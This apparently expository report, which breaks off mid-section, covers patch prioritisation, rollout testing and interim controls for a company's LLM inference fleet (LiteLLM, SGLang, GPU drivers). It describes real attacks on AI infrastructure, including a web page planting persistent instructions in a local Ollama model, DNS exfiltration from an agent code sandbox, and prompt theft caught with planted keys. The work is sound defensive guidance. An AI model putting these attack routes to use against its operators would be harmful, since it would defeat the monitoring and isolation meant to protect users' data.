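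Most of the CVSS scores came from software vendors and other outside providers. Without these, CVSS identified only one later-exploited flaw in the 2025 group and none in the 2026 group. NIST now scores fewer flaws itself, so an operator's tools should read the outside scores too.

The test gives little evidence about fast attacks because it starts on day 30 and leaves out the 92 flaws that CISA had already listed by then. In a second run from day 7, EPSS led 23 to 14 out of 60 in 2025 and 6 to 5 out of 16 in 2026. Both runs used EPSS version 4, so version 5 may do better.

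Combining signals may help. Shimizu and Hashimoto (2025), in *Vulnerability Management Chaining*, treated a flaw as urgent if its CVSS score was at least 7 and it was either in the KEV catalogue or had an EPSS score of at least 8.8%. Selecting by CVSS alone found 90% of the exploited flaws, but only 0.5% of the flaws it selected were exploited. The combined rule found 85.6% of the exploited flaws, and 9.1% of the flaws it selected were exploited. However, the EPSS and KEV data came from the same date, so some of the signals may already have reflected the attacks they were supposed to predict.

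The methods also rarely agree on the most urgent flaws. In the study that Hellsten and colleagues cite, researchers ranked 600 Microsoft flaws with CVSS, EPSS, SSVC and Microsoft's own index, and only five appeared in the top 100 of all four. Hellsten and colleagues also found strong disagreement when they applied four methods to a model of the Ukrainian power network that attackers hit in 2015.

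### How fast attacks and repairs happen

LMDeploy is an inference framework with far fewer users than vLLM. Its image loader fetched any web address a user supplied, including addresses inside the operator's network (CVE-2026-33626). Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33626* (2026) gives a timeline of what happened after the project announced the flaw, with all times in UTC:

| Event | Time | Before the first attack |
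|---|---|---|
| Advisory on the project's own GitHub page | 18 April, 15:09 | 84 hours 26 minutes |
| Record in the NVD | 20 April, 21:16 | 30 hours 19 minutes |
| Entry in the GitHub Advisory Database | 21 April, 15:04 | 12 hours 31 minutes |
| First attack on Sysdig's decoy server | 22 April, 03:35 | |

Sysdig counts from the database entry because advisories on individual project pages are hard to search. The company set up the decoy only after the advisory appeared, so it may have missed earlier attempts elsewhere. The attacker spent eight minutes looking for cloud credentials and internal services. No public exploit code existed, but Sysdig thinks the advisory contained enough detail to write some. The company adds that language models make writing exploits easier, but the timeline doesn't show whether this attacker used one.

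Ranking flaws by severity would have given little warning. The Hacker News (2026) puts this flaw's CVSS score at 7.5, below thousands of flaws scored 9.8. It also wasn't in the KEV catalogue when Sysdig published its report. The first recorded attempt to exploit LiteLLM's CVE-2026-42208 came about 36 hours after the GitHub entry. Two cases can't establish a typical time, but both involve the kind of software that the example company exposes to the internet.

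Repairs usually take much longer. Organisations fully fixed only 26% of KEV flaws in 2025, down from 38% a year earlier, according to Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches, cited in Tenable's *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026). The median time to fix a flaw completely rose to 43 days.

### Setting deadlines

CISA changed the deadlines for US federal agencies on 10 June 2026. An older directive gave agencies 14 days for most new KEV entries, however dangerous the flaw was to a particular system. CISA (2026) explains that the new one, BOD 26-04, also takes account of whether the system is exposed, whether attackers can automate the attack and how much control they gain. CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* lists all 16 combinations:

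| In KEV | Publicly exposed | Automatable | Limit if the attacker gains partial control | Limit if the attacker gains total control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | Next system upgrade | Next system upgrade |
| No | No | Yes | 60 days | 60 days |
| No | Yes | No | 60 days | 14 days |
| No | Yes | Yes | 14 days | 3 days |
| Yes | No | No | 14 days | 14 days |
| Yes | No | Yes | 14 days | 3 days and a check for intruders |
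| Yes | Yes | No | 14 days | 3 days and a check for intruders |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 3 days | 3 days and a check for intruders |

FedRAMP (2026), the US programme that certifies cloud services for government use, says agencies must follow these limits from 7 December 2026. Cloud providers in the programme must also assume, unless they have evidence to the contrary, that attackers can automate an attack.

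Inside Privacy points out that the time limit for fixing a flaw can change with the facts, so taking a system off the internet can extend it. Tenable's *How CISA BOD 26-04 redefines vulnerability management metrics for security leaders* estimates that this can lengthen the limits for 76.7% of a system's flaws. According to Tenable, CISA found that only 1% of findings at one large agency needed a fix within three days and over 60% could wait for the next upgrade.

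The federal limits would have been too long for LMDeploy. On an exposed server, an automatable flaw that gives partial control and isn't in the KEV catalogue has a 14-day limit, but Sysdig recorded an attack after half a day. Even the three-day limit would have been too long for operators who relied on the GitHub database. FedRAMP stresses that the limits are maximums.

The example company can base its time limits for fixes on the attack times and the number of hosts it can update. It should count from the first public notice, because attacks can start before its scanner finds the vulnerability.

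| Situation | Company's limit | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Serious flaw in the gateway or SGLang that strangers can reach | Update or interim control within 8 hours, fixed version within 3 days | The LMDeploy attack came after 12.5 hours |
| Flaw that lets a customer break out on a rented host | 7 days | Ten hosts a night takes five nights, with two in reserve |
| The same flaw on the chat hosts | 30 days | Another 15 nights, after the rented hosts |
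| Flaw that doesn't affect the fleet as configured | No deadline, but a new check when the configuration changes | The reason for the exemption may stop applying |

If attackers are already exploiting a gateway flaw, the company should also look for intruders. According to Inside Privacy, CISA advises agencies to start identifying affected systems within two hours of a KEV entry, then to collect evidence and install critical patches, in that order, within the first 24 hours. The order matters because a restart erases whatever an intruder left in memory.

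The 30-day limit for the chat hosts is a compromise. It is shorter than the median repair time in Verizon's data, but it relies on SGLang being up to date.

### The four findings in order

The federal rules and the company's own limits both put the four flaws in a different order from their scores:

| Place | Flaw | Place by score | Federal limit | SSVC outcome | Company's action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
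| 1 | LiteLLM CVE-2026-59822 | 3 | 3 days | Out-of-cycle | Update or isolate the gateway within 8 hours and look for intruders |
| 2 | Driver CVE-2026-24190 | 4 | 14 days | Scheduled | Update the 50 rented hosts within 7 days |
| 3 | SGLang CVE-2026-5760 | 2 | Next system upgrade | Defer | Keep loading only approved models, and install a fix with a routine image update |
| 4 | Virtual GPU Manager CVE-2026-47574 | 1 | None | None | Record it as not affecting the fleet |

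The LiteLLM flaw comes first because attacks have already happened, attackers need no valid key, and the gateway stores the credentials for everything behind it. The company only has to replace the gateway's image, so this fix hardly delays the driver updates.

The driver flaw moves from last place to second. CERT/CC defines a system as publicly exposed if untrusted people can reach it over a public network, and a rented host fits that definition. Compliance Hub reports that in August CISA gave agencies two weeks to fix an old local flaw in a Linux account library, the same limit as for the driver flaw. The company should also rank whole updates, since one driver release fixes many flaws. The newest release fixes the flaws in the September bulletin as well as this one, so the update is more urgent than a score of 7.8 suggests.

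The order depends on several assumptions:

- **LiteLLM:** The gateway runs a version older than 1.84.0 with its MCP routes open. If the company had blocked those routes before the attacks began, the update could wait for routine maintenance.
- **Driver:** The rented hosts still run a version from before the May fixes, nobody has published exploit code, and attackers can't automate the whole attack because they first have to open an account and pay. If the attack could be automated, the federal limit would be three days, and the company would have to update about 17 rented hosts a night instead of ten.
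- **SGLang:** The flaw isn't in the KEV catalogue, and nobody can load an unapproved model. If an engineer can load any public model onto a test host with access to the company's network, the flaw belongs in second place or higher.
- **Virtual GPU Manager:** The inventory is complete. If 40 hosts are missing from it, the company can't be sure that none of them runs this software.

LiteLLM's flaw became public in July and the driver's in May, so by December the company has missed its own limits for both. The driver's delay is a reason to update the rented hosts first and check them for signs that a customer has broken out. Three months have passed since CISA confirmed attacks on LiteLLM, so the company should also replace the stored keys once the gateway is secure.

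## Testing and installing updates on a running GPU fleet

The two most urgent fixes on the company's list interrupt the service to different degrees. The company can start the new LiteLLM gateway beside the old one, move the traffic over and stop the old one. A new GPU driver replaces part of the operating system kernel, so the company has to drain the host, stop every program that uses the GPU and usually restart the machine. SGLang, like LiteLLM, needs only new processes, but the old copy fills the GPU memory and has to stop before the new one can load the model, so the host can't answer requests until the model has loaded.

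### Updating SGLang

An SGLang update begins with the image's lock file, which should list a version and a hash for every Python package. For a security fix, the engineer should change only the affected package and whatever it requires. A build that also updates 40 other packages makes it hard to find the cause of a fault.

The team runs the new image on a test host with the same GPU model as the chat hosts, and then on three of the 150 chat hosts, a trial group called a canary. *RTP-LLM* (2026), Alibaba's account of its own inference engine, describes a canary step in which engineers compare the new version's error rates, abnormal outputs, latency and resource use with those of the version still in service. If something gets worse, they pause the rollout and may return to the old version.

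The smaller the fault, the longer the canary has to run. Suppose the chat service receives ten million requests a day and 0.01% of them fail, a rate that Alibaba's service stayed below on nearly all days late in an 80-day period. The three canary hosts handle 200,000 requests a day, of which 20 fail. If the new version doubles the failure rate, 40 requests fail in a full day instead of 20, but in an hour about 1.7 fail instead of 0.8, a difference too small to notice. The company's eight-hour limit for serious flaws that strangers can reach leaves time for only a short canary run, which will catch only large faults, so the team has to keep comparing failure rates while it updates the remaining hosts.

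After the canary, the team updates the other hosts in batches of 15. The update is complete when the inventory shows the new digest on all 150 hosts. This may happen after the rollout tool reports success, because a host like chat-017 can miss the update.

Each host keeps the previous image, so rolling back takes about as long as the update did. Rolling back also restores the flaw, so the company needs an interim control in place first. The company should back up the gateway's database before updating the gateway, because the new version may change the database's structure in a way the old version can't read.

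### Tests for an AI service

A successful start and a passed health check are weak evidence that an inference framework works. *Beyond Microservices* (2026) cites a study of five inference engines in which over 35% of 929 bugs caused wrong outputs, hangs or other symptoms rather than crashes.

**Compatibility.** An NVIDIA driver runs programs built for older CUDA versions, but a program built for a newer major version normally needs a newer driver. CUDA 13, for example, needs at least R580. If a new SGLang image needs a newer driver, the company has to update the driver first. Hosts will then run the old image on the new driver during the rollout, so the company should test that combination as well as the new image on the new driver. Meta tests its network cards in a similar way, according to *From ASIC to Fleet* (2026). When it tests new firmware, it keeps the driver and kernel at known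 good versions, and vice versa, so that it can trace a failure to the part that changed.

Framework release notes describe removed features and changed defaults. For example, vLLM 0.11.0 removed its old engine, so anyone who had selected that engine had to change their configuration when upgrading.

**Changed outputs.** Operators can send the same prompts to the old and new versions and compare the answers, but a difference doesn't prove that the update caused it. Answers vary even when nothing has changed, including at temperature zero, where a model always picks the most likely next token. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) found that repeated prompts gave different outputs about a quarter of the time with gpt-4o-mini and less than a tenth of the time with llama3.1-8b.

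The variation comes partly from rounding. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total slightly. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that an inference server groups a request with other users' requests, and that a different group can change the order of calculation. If two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer then changes too. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) notes that driver and library updates can also change the rounding.

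The team can remove most of this variation for a test. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) sent requests one at a time and turned off prefix caching, which reuses earlier work on prompts that begin alike. The outputs then repeated exactly. If the old SGLang version gives the same answers every time under these conditions and the new version's answers differ from them, the update caused the difference, though this test doesn't show whether the new answers are worse.

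**Accuracy.** *The Silent Hyperparameter* (Pape, Evertz and Schönherr, 2026) compared several inference engines running the same models with the same settings and found scores up to 16.6 percentage points apart. The largest gaps came from hidden defaults. Ollama penalised repeated words by default, and turning this off raised one model's score on a mathematics test by 11.67 points. The study doesn't show how much scores change between versions of one engine, but a new version can change a default, so the company should set such values explicitly. One model's resistance to prompts designed to defeat its safety training also varied by 8.9 points between engines, so the test set should include requests that the model ought to refuse.

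Small losses are hard to separate from chance. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, recommend comparing the two versions question by question. Suppose the company has a fixed set of 5,000 questions and gets these results:

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 3,880 | 120 |
| Old version wrong | 80 | 920 |

Accuracy has fallen from 80% to 79.2%. If the company treated the scores as coming from separate samples of questions, it would calculate that a drop at least this large happens by chance about 16% of the time, and would probably ignore it. But both versions answered the same questions, so only the 200 on which they differ help to compare them. If the versions were equally good, each change would be as likely to help as to hurt, and the chance of 120 or more losses among the 200 would be about 0.3%,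 so the drop is probably real. With this method, Kübler and colleagues could detect drops as small as 0.3%. A small test set can't do that. In a 198-question science test that Pape and colleagues used, one answer changes the score by about half a percentage point.

Even a real loss of 0.8 points doesn't justify running a gateway or framework with a serious flaw that strangers can reach. The company should install the fix first, then look for the cause of the loss.

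**Speed and memory.** The team should measure the time to the first token, the time per later token and the free GPU memory under a realistic load, including the longest prompts the service accepts. Some faults appear only after hours, when the server has repeatedly failed to release memory, so Alibaba's tests repeatedly allocate and release memory and include cancelled requests and timeouts.

*A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, 2025) describes three infrastructure bugs that made Claude models' answers worse, even though the company ran benchmarks and tried changes on canary groups first. The benchmarks missed the problem partly because Claude often recovered from isolated mistakes. One bug sent 0.8% of requests for one model to the wrong servers. A routine change to how traffic was distributed later raised the share to 16% in the worst hour, and staff didn't immediately connect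 the complaints with that change. Anthropic's remedies included running more sensitive tests continuously on production systems. The example company could send its test questions to updated and older hosts every hour and log the image digest with each answer.

### Updating the driver

A driver update takes longer and is harder to undo. The company drains the host, stops SGLang, installs the driver, reboots the host, checks that the kernel has loaded the new version, and restarts SGLang. The canary group needs at least one host for each GPU model, because a driver that works on an H100 may fail on an RTX A6000.

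A restart can also expose faults that have nothing to do with the driver. At Meta, about 3% of servers with a new network card began failing to start over the network. The bug had always been in the card's firmware, but a later configuration change triggered it, and finding it took three weeks. Before rolling out a new driver, a company should restart a few hosts with their old driver. If one doesn't come back, the new driver isn't the cause. The company should also confirm that the management controller works, since it is used to repair hosts that won't start.

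Once a host is empty, the company can also update the kernel, the Container Toolkit and the controller's firmware, which avoids draining the host again. But a fault then has four possible causes. A reasonable compromise is to test the changes one at a time on the canary hosts and install them together on the rest.

Some operators test machines for much longer before using them. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a test of 2 to 2.5 hours that stresses the GPUs, processor and connections of every host that returns from repair. After a driver update, the example company could run such a test only on canary hosts and any host that behaves oddly.

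### How long the rollout takes

The duration is the number of batches multiplied by the time per batch:

- Driver: 200 hosts, ten at a time, make 20 batches. At 90 minutes each, they take 30 hours.
- SGLang: 150 hosts, 15 at a time, make ten batches. At 20 minutes each, they take 3 hours 20 minutes.

Adding the 2.5-hour test to every driver batch would raise the total from 30 hours to 80. The company plans to update only one batch of ten hosts a night, which leaves a day to notice faults before the next. In an emergency it could run the batches back to back.

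The size of a batch depends on spare capacity. The company can take out the hosts that it doesn't need for the current load, minus a reserve for failures. With a reserve of five, the 150 chat hosts might give these figures, if the load stayed the same throughout:

| Load | Hosts needed | Largest batch | Driver update | SGLang update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evening peak | 140 | 5 | 45 hours | 10 hours |
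| Daytime | 130 | 15 | 15 hours | 3 hours 20 minutes |
| Night | 95 | 50 | 4 hours 30 minutes | 1 hour |

Updating at night is ten times as fast as updating at the peak. But a batch of 50 puts a third of the chat service on a new driver at once, and if a fault appears only under the morning load, the company has too few other hosts to carry that load. Hosts that don't return to service after the update also use up the reserve. At Meta's rate of 3%, the company would lose four or five of the 150 hosts, nearly the whole reserve.

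Even large operators can be slow to install updates. Meta's regular maintenance takes at least about 60 days to install new network card firmware on more than 90% of its hosts. A separate service for targeted upgrades, which checks how many hosts each region can spare, finished one release in under four weeks. It also reached the 5–10% of hosts that regular maintenance kept missing because a neighbouring machine was being repaired.

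### Hosts with other people's work on them

Updating the 50 rented hosts takes only five batches, or seven and a half hours. Getting customers off the hosts is harder. A chat request ends within minutes, but a customer's training job may run for weeks, and a container that uses a GPU can't normally move to another host while it runs.

*Sandman* (2026), a paper on a service that runs AI agents' code in isolation during training, reports that 19 jobs failed during one rolling update of the machines and eight during another, when the updates did not wait for running work to finish. The paper attributes a loss of 1,155 hours of computing on NVIDIA B200 GPUs to the first update and 154 hours to the second. Only nine of the first 19 failures showed clear signs that a host had disappeared, so the updates may not have caused all of them.

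Rental contracts usually require some notice before maintenance. If the example company promised seven days' notice, it could not start maintenance until after its own seven-day deadline for fixing flaws that let customers break out. Its contracts should therefore allow shorter notice, such as 24 hours, for serious security fixes. Customers may dislike that clause, but on a shared host it protects them from one another. Without it, one customer who needs three more days would leave everyone else on the host exposed during that time.

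Having more empty hosts helps more than working faster. If eight of the 50 hosts are free, the company can update those, ask the customers on eight others to move there, update the hosts they left, and repeat. At one round a day, the 42 occupied hosts take six days, which is within the seven-day limit. With five free hosts, it takes nine days and misses the limit.

### What hurried updates have broken

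In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled about 8.5 million Windows computers (Morrow, 2024, *The global tech outage showed how we’re just one mistake away*). Many had to be repaired by hand. Installing the update on a small canary group first would have limited the damage to a small fraction of those machines.

The outages of November 2026 are weaker evidence against haste. Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, said that institutions were updating their systems and that some "are not coming back as expected". The pressure is real. Observer's *Why Major Technology Systems Keep Experiencing Outages, and What Leaders Should Do* (2026) reports that Microsoft's November release addressed 1,235 flaws, compared with 63 a year earlier. But the causes given for the individual outages differ. The dates come from KSL's *Tech outages are piling up,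 and AI is raising the stakes*, which carries an Associated Press report:

| System | Date | Stated cause |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 | 11 November | Hidden defect in a network fix, together with a traffic surge and reduced server capacity |
| US air traffic network | 13 November | A newly installed router flooded the network |
| JPMorgan Chase | 16 November | Software bug |
| Apple | 17 November | Internal update |
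| NSA's classified network | 17 November | A security patch, according to Clayton; routine maintenance, according to the NSA |

Only the NSA outage has an official link to a security patch. Cyprus Mail's *NSA hit by outage as US tech disruptions mount* (2026) reports that Clayton blamed patches for a flaw in the programming language PHP that AI had helped to find. Microsoft hardly rushed its network fix, which it had begun installing in the summer. The slow rollout didn't reveal the defect because it appeared only under heavy traffic with servers missing. The example company will create similar conditions whenever it drains hosts, so it should test each new version at the load a host will carry when a full batch is out of service.

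### The malicious LiteLLM releases

On 24 March 2026, attackers uploaded versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 of LiteLLM to PyPI. Both contained a program that collected cloud credentials, database passwords, SSH keys and other secrets and sent them to the attackers. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) traces the attack to an access token stolen through a compromised copy of Trivy, a scanner that LiteLLM used for security checks.

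PyPI blocked the versions 2 hours and 32 minutes after the upload, and by then users had downloaded them more than 119,000 times. PyPI estimates that 40–50% of all LiteLLM installations fetched the newest version automatically. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says the packages were available for only about 40 minutes, but it treats anyone who installed LiteLLM without a fixed version between 10:39 and 16:00 UTC as possibly affected. Operators should use the longer window when they check their build logs. Users of LiteLLM's official Docker image were not affected because its build used fixed versions of its dependencies.

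The attack was discovered quickly, partly by luck. According to Trend Micro's *Your AI stack just handed over your root keys*, a bug in the malware started endless copies of a process and crashed a machine, which drew attention to the attack. *Dependency cooldowns* lists further poisoned packages from the same campaign up to June, including xinference, another inference framework.

### Deciding when to wait

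The usual defence is a cooldown, in which the installer ignores any package version less than a few days old. *Package managers need to cool down* (2026) cites a review of ten such attacks, eight of which lasted less than a week. Seven days is also the most common cooldown. In *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects*, Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues (2026) found that it made up 64.3% of the general delays set by popular projects.

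Waiting to install a new version leaves systems exposed when that version fixes a flaw. Sysdig recorded the first attack on LiteLLM's key check on 26 April, six days after the project's advisory, so a seven-day wait from the advisory would have ended a day after the attack. The attack on LMDeploy came even sooner. The March incident posed the same problem, because 1.82.6, the last clean version before the attack, still had the configuration flaw that the next clean release, 1.83.0, fixed on 30 March.

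*Dependency cooldown considered harmful* argues that a waiting period keeps the installer from seeing new security fixes while an up-to-date vulnerability checker keeps rejecting the old version, so the build fails. It recommends lock files and a test environment instead. A test environment would not have stopped the LiteLLM malware, which PyPI says ran on installation and so could steal any secrets on the build machine. Builds should run without production credentials and with access only to the servers they need.

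Pinned hashes solve a different part of the problem. If the lock file specifies a version and hash, the installer rejects any other file, even one an attacker adds to an existing release. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) notes that PyPI now rejects new files for releases older than 14 days, but newer releases still depend on the hash. A hash doesn't show whether the original file was clean. Someone who refreshed a lock file at 11:00 UTC on 24 March could have pinned the malware, so the company needs both measures.

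It also needs an exception for security fixes. The update tools Dependabot and Renovate skip the waiting period for these by default, and pip and uv let a user override it. An engineer must be able to trigger the exception by hand, because the automatic alert can come days late. The trigger should be an advisory and not the release's own description, since an attacker can describe malware as an urgent fix. These rules would suit the example company:

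| Release | Wait | Check before installation |
|---|---|---|
| Routine version of a Python package | 7 days | No reports of malware |
| Fix for a flaw that affects the fleet | None | The same version exists in the project's own repository, and the short tests pass |
| Scanners and other build tools | 7 days, unless they have a flaw themselves | Pinned hash, no access to production secrets |
| Routine GPU driver | Canary at once, other hosts after 7 days | No faults on the canary hosts |

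The repository check would have exposed the March releases, because the attackers uploaded them directly to PyPI and bypassed the project's normal release process.

The rule for drivers matters because NVIDIA can release a fixed driver weeks before the bulletin announcing the flaws. If the September fix for the company's own branch came out on 9 September, as driver 615.71.09 did, a rollout starting on 16 September at ten hosts a night would have reached 140 of the 200 hosts, including all the rented ones, before the bulletin.

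## Protecting a service while a flaw stays unpatched

Some flaws have no fixed version to install, and others have one that the operator can't use yet. Until the operator can install a fixed version, the service depends on interim controls. The reason for the delay determines how long those controls have to last and what could replace them.

### Why a flaw stays open

| Reason | Example | Way out |
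|---|---|---|
| No fix exists | Several SGLang flaws published in July 2026 | Local patch, or do without the feature |
| The maintainer doesn't answer | Ollama's updater on Windows | Local patch, or another product |
| A fix exists, but no release contains it | Address check missing from SGLang 1.0.0 | Add that change to the company's own build |
| The fix is incomplete | Container Toolkit 1.16.2, SGLang's ShadowMQ fixes | Keep the interim controls after the update |
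| The fix breaks the service | A new SGLang version that fails on the canary hosts | Add only the security change to the old version |
| The component is no longer supported | Driver branch R570 | Replace it by a fixed date |

A "no fix" entry can be out of date. Wiz's *CVE-2026-5760*, a page about one SGLang flaw, also lists five others from 30 July 2026 with no fix, two of which score 9.8. The example company should check SGLang's later releases before it spends a week on a workaround. Some hardware flaws never get a fix, so a setting such as memory error correction becomes a permanent protection.

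Even the newest release may lack a finished fix. SGLang 1.0.0, released on 4 December 2026, doesn't contain two security fixes that its developers had finished, according to *SGLang v1.0.0 공개* (2026), a post on the Korean PyTorch forum. One adds key checks to the server for image-generating models. The other stops SGLang from fetching media from private network addresses. Attackers exploited the same mistake in LMDeploy in April. The example company can cover the second gap with a firewall rule that blocks its SGLang hosts from contacting other internal machines, which they have little reason to do.

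Waiting for a patch is sometimes reasonable. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-10775* (2026) describes a flaw in SGLang's cache that can cause a denial of service. Someone had written a fix, but it was still awaiting acceptance when INCIBE last changed the record, seven weeks after publication. The flaw is difficult to exploit, requires local access, and has a severity score of 3.6.

A fix can also turn out to be incomplete, as with the Container Toolkit. Keeping a firewall rule for a few weeks after an update takes little effort and guards against this.

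### Ollama's updater on Windows

Ollama's Windows program downloads its own updates in the background and installs them without the user's approval. In January 2026, the security company Striga reported two flaws in this process. In CVE-2026-42248, the function that should check an update's digital signature always reports success, though the macOS version checks signatures properly. In CVE-2026-42249, the server's response can influence where Ollama saves the file, which could be the folder of programs that Windows starts at every login.

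Together, the flaws let someone who controls the update response install a persistent program on the computer. Controlling the response is difficult because the attacker has to take over Ollama's update servers, intercept the connection with a forged certificate, or already have some access to the computer.

Help Net Security's *Unpatched flaws turn Ollama’s auto-updater into a persistent RCE vector, researchers say* reports that Striga got no reply from Ollama's official security address. One maintainer acknowledged the report by personal email, then stopped answering. After five weeks, Poland's computer emergency response team, CERT Polska, took over the coordination. CERT Polska (2026) published the flaws on 29 April, 92 days after the first report, and confirmed that versions 0.12.10 to 0.17.5 were vulnerable. Striga found the same code in every version up to 0.22.0. Version 0.23.0, the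 newest when Help Net Security wrote its article, still had no fix.

The advice was to switch off automatic updates, which stops Ollama from requesting them. The Hacker News also recommends removing Ollama's shortcut from the Startup folder. But a computer with automatic updates off also misses fixes for other flaws, such as the memory leak CVE-2026-7482, until someone installs them by hand. The example company's servers run Linux, so the problem affects only employees' Windows computers. The company can offer those employees an installer it has checked on an internal page and remind them when a new version is important to install.

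### Keeping attackers away from the flaw

The simplest control is a firewall rule that lets only certain machines reach a server. If the example company's SGLang hosts accept connections only from the gateway and the monitoring system, a stranger who knows of an SGLang flaw can't connect to them directly. The rule doesn't stop a harmful request that the gateway passes on, or an attacker who has already taken over the gateway.

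On a personal computer, the user's own browser can get past such a rule. *A Malicious Webpage Could Poison Your Local AI Model Behind NVIDIA NemoClaw* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes this for Ollama on Windows when used with NemoClaw, NVIDIA's software for AI agents. A malicious web page could make a visitor's browser contact the local Ollama server, which required no login, and plant lasting instructions in the model.

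Authentication in front of the server blocks anyone without a valid key, but many AI projects leave authentication off by default. *We Scanned 1 Million Exposed AI Services* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that the security company Intruder scanned a million AI services exposed to the internet and found a significant number without any login. The check works best in a separate program, because a server's own check can come too late. On one vLLM route, the video attack worked before the server checked for a key.

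Authentication doesn't stop an attack by a customer with a valid key. SGLang 1.0.0 reduces this risk by requiring a separate administrator key for management functions, such as replacing the model's weights. The release also replaces the old gateway with a new router that can't check customers' keys, limit request rates or encrypt connections. Operators who switch to the router need another program in front of it to do these things.

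That program needs patches as well. On 18 November 2026, several research teams published five critical flaws in NGINX, a web server that often does this job. Infosecurity Magazine's *Five Critical Vulnerabilities Found in NGINX* explains that attackers can use two of them only if the server supports HTTP/2, a version of the web's transfer protocol. Operators who couldn't update at once could turn HTTP/2 off, but that didn't protect them from the other three flaws. One of those affects servers that use the newer HTTP/3 and forward requests to another server, a plausible setup in front of an inference framework.

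Switching off a feature works best when the flaw is confined to that feature and nobody needs it. SGLang's CVE-2026-111391, published on 16 October 2026 with a score of 9.2, is in a debugging tool that treats part of a caller's request as Python code. An attacker can escape the restrictions meant to make this safe. The tool requires no login, but it is available only if the operator sets a network port for it. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-111391* (2026) lists versions 0.5.10 to 0.5.22 as affected and names no fixed version. A production server doesn't need the tool, so the example company leaves the port unset. The company's daily inventory comparison should include this setting, because an engineer who switches the tool on to investigate a fault also exposes the flaw.

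A filter at the gateway can reject requests by path, size or content, and filtering by path is the most dependable. A list of permitted paths is safer than a list of forbidden ones because it also blocks functions that nobody thought about, and it can be short because the company's chat API needs only a few paths. Filters that look for known attack patterns miss variations. A filter and the server behind it can also interpret the same request differently, as happened with malformed addresses in Starlette. Filtering by path doesn't help when the flaw is in a function that customers need.

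If a harmful model file can trigger the flaw, the company can load only approved files. This does not block harmful requests, and its value depends on whether someone inspects each file before approving it.

Of these controls, only a local patch removes the flaw itself. For open-source software such as SGLang, the company has to test the change, build its own image, and repeat the work for each new release until the project has its own fix. It should also record the patch in a VEX statement so that scanners can stop reporting the flaw. A patch proposed by a stranger on GitHub needs the same review as any other outside code.

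### Limiting what an attacker gains

Other controls limit the damage if an attack succeeds. SGLang can run under an ordinary user account, in a container with a read-only file system and only the credentials it needs. An attacker who takes over SGLang then needs a second flaw, for example in the GPU driver, to take over the host. Even without one, the attacker can still access the prompts and the model.

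On the rented hosts, the company could give each customer a separate virtual machine, as Meta does for each user of Muse, its AI assistant. TechRadar's *Meta Muse can be hacked to access user private chats* reports that researchers at NebuSec broke out of the assistant's container and became root in the virtual machine. They didn't demonstrate access to the underlying machine or to other users' data. Their work doesn't prove that the boundary would withstand a determined attack, and November's KVM flaw shows that such boundaries can fail.

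If a company rents each host to one customer at a time, customers don't share a kernel, driver or GPU. The company then has to wipe the host and check its firmware between customers. Renting whole hosts is expensive if most customers need only one of a host's GPUs.

Blocking outgoing connections makes it harder for an intruder to download tools or send out stolen data. It also stops attackers from making a server contact them. The security company GreyNoise set up fake AI systems and recorded more than 91,000 attack sessions between October 2025 and January 2026. In one campaign, according to TechRadar's *Hackers are going after top LLM services by cracking misconfigured proxies*, attackers abused functions such as model downloads to make servers connect to the attackers' own machine, which confirmed that the servers were vulnerable.

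Blocking a service's network access can leave some routes open. Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore Code Interpreter, which runs code for AI agents, has a mode that is supposed to have no network access but still allows DNS queries, which look up the network addresses for names. The security company BeyondTrust showed that an attacker could hide commands and stolen data in these queries, according to The Hacker News' *AI Flaws in Amazon Bedrock, LangSmith, and SGLang Enable Data Exfiltration* (2026). Amazon considered the behaviour intended, but told customers who need complete isolation to use a stricter mode and recommended a DNS firewall.

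The example company should block connections in the network as well as on each host, because an intruder with root can change the host's own firewall. In the Muse test, root access also let the researchers get around the service that monitored outgoing traffic. The company's SGLang hosts should use a DNS server that answers only for internal names. Even then, someone who controls SGLang can put stolen data into an ordinary answer to a chat request.

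Closer monitoring can shorten an attack, though it can't prevent one. An inference server that starts a command shell should set off an alarm at any hour. After a break-in in July 2026, the model-sharing platform Hugging Face changed its alerts so that a serious signal reaches somebody on duty within minutes, every day of the week (Hugging Face, *Security incident disclosure*, 2026).

Planted credentials can reveal thefts that set off no alarm. Between July and November 2026, researchers at the security company Dragos put unique web links and credentials into about two million prompts and sent the prompts through AI hosting companies. Each item appeared in only one prompt, so any use of it proved that someone had read that prompt. Network Security Magazine's *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* reports that the earliest breach began in mid-July and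 that attackers used planted Amazon keys for tens of thousands of calls. The example company can put a fake provider key in the gateway's database and a different one on each SGLang host. If the fake key from chat-017 turns up somewhere, the company knows which host to examine. The company learns very little if no fake key turns up, because a thief may never try the key.

Taking the service offline stops every attack that arrives through it, but doesn't remove an intruder or invalidate stolen keys. A shutdown is justified if attackers are already exploiting a flaw that the other controls don't cover. Often a partial shutdown is enough, such as turning off image input while text chat continues. The company should decide in advance who may order a shutdown at night, since an engineer on call will hesitate to stop the whole business on their own authority.

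### SGLang CVE-2026-5760

On 20 April 2026, CERT/CC published a note about CVE-2026-5760, a flaw in SGLang's reranking function, which sorts documents by relevance to a query. A model file can include a chat template, a short text that determines how the server arranges the model's input. The reranking function processed these templates with Jinja, a Python library, without Jinja's sandbox, which restricts what a template can do. A template in a malicious model could therefore run its own code on the server.

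CERT/CC published its note without an official patch because SGLang's maintainers didn't respond during coordination. The note recommended replacing the ordinary Jinja environment with the sandboxed one. CISA's assessment from the same day, included in the CVE Program's *CVE-2026-5760* (2026), recorded that exploit code was already public.

The attack needs two events. The operator has to load the malicious model, and then someone has to use the reranking function. This second person can be an honest customer with a valid key and a normal request, which makes some common controls nearly useless here:

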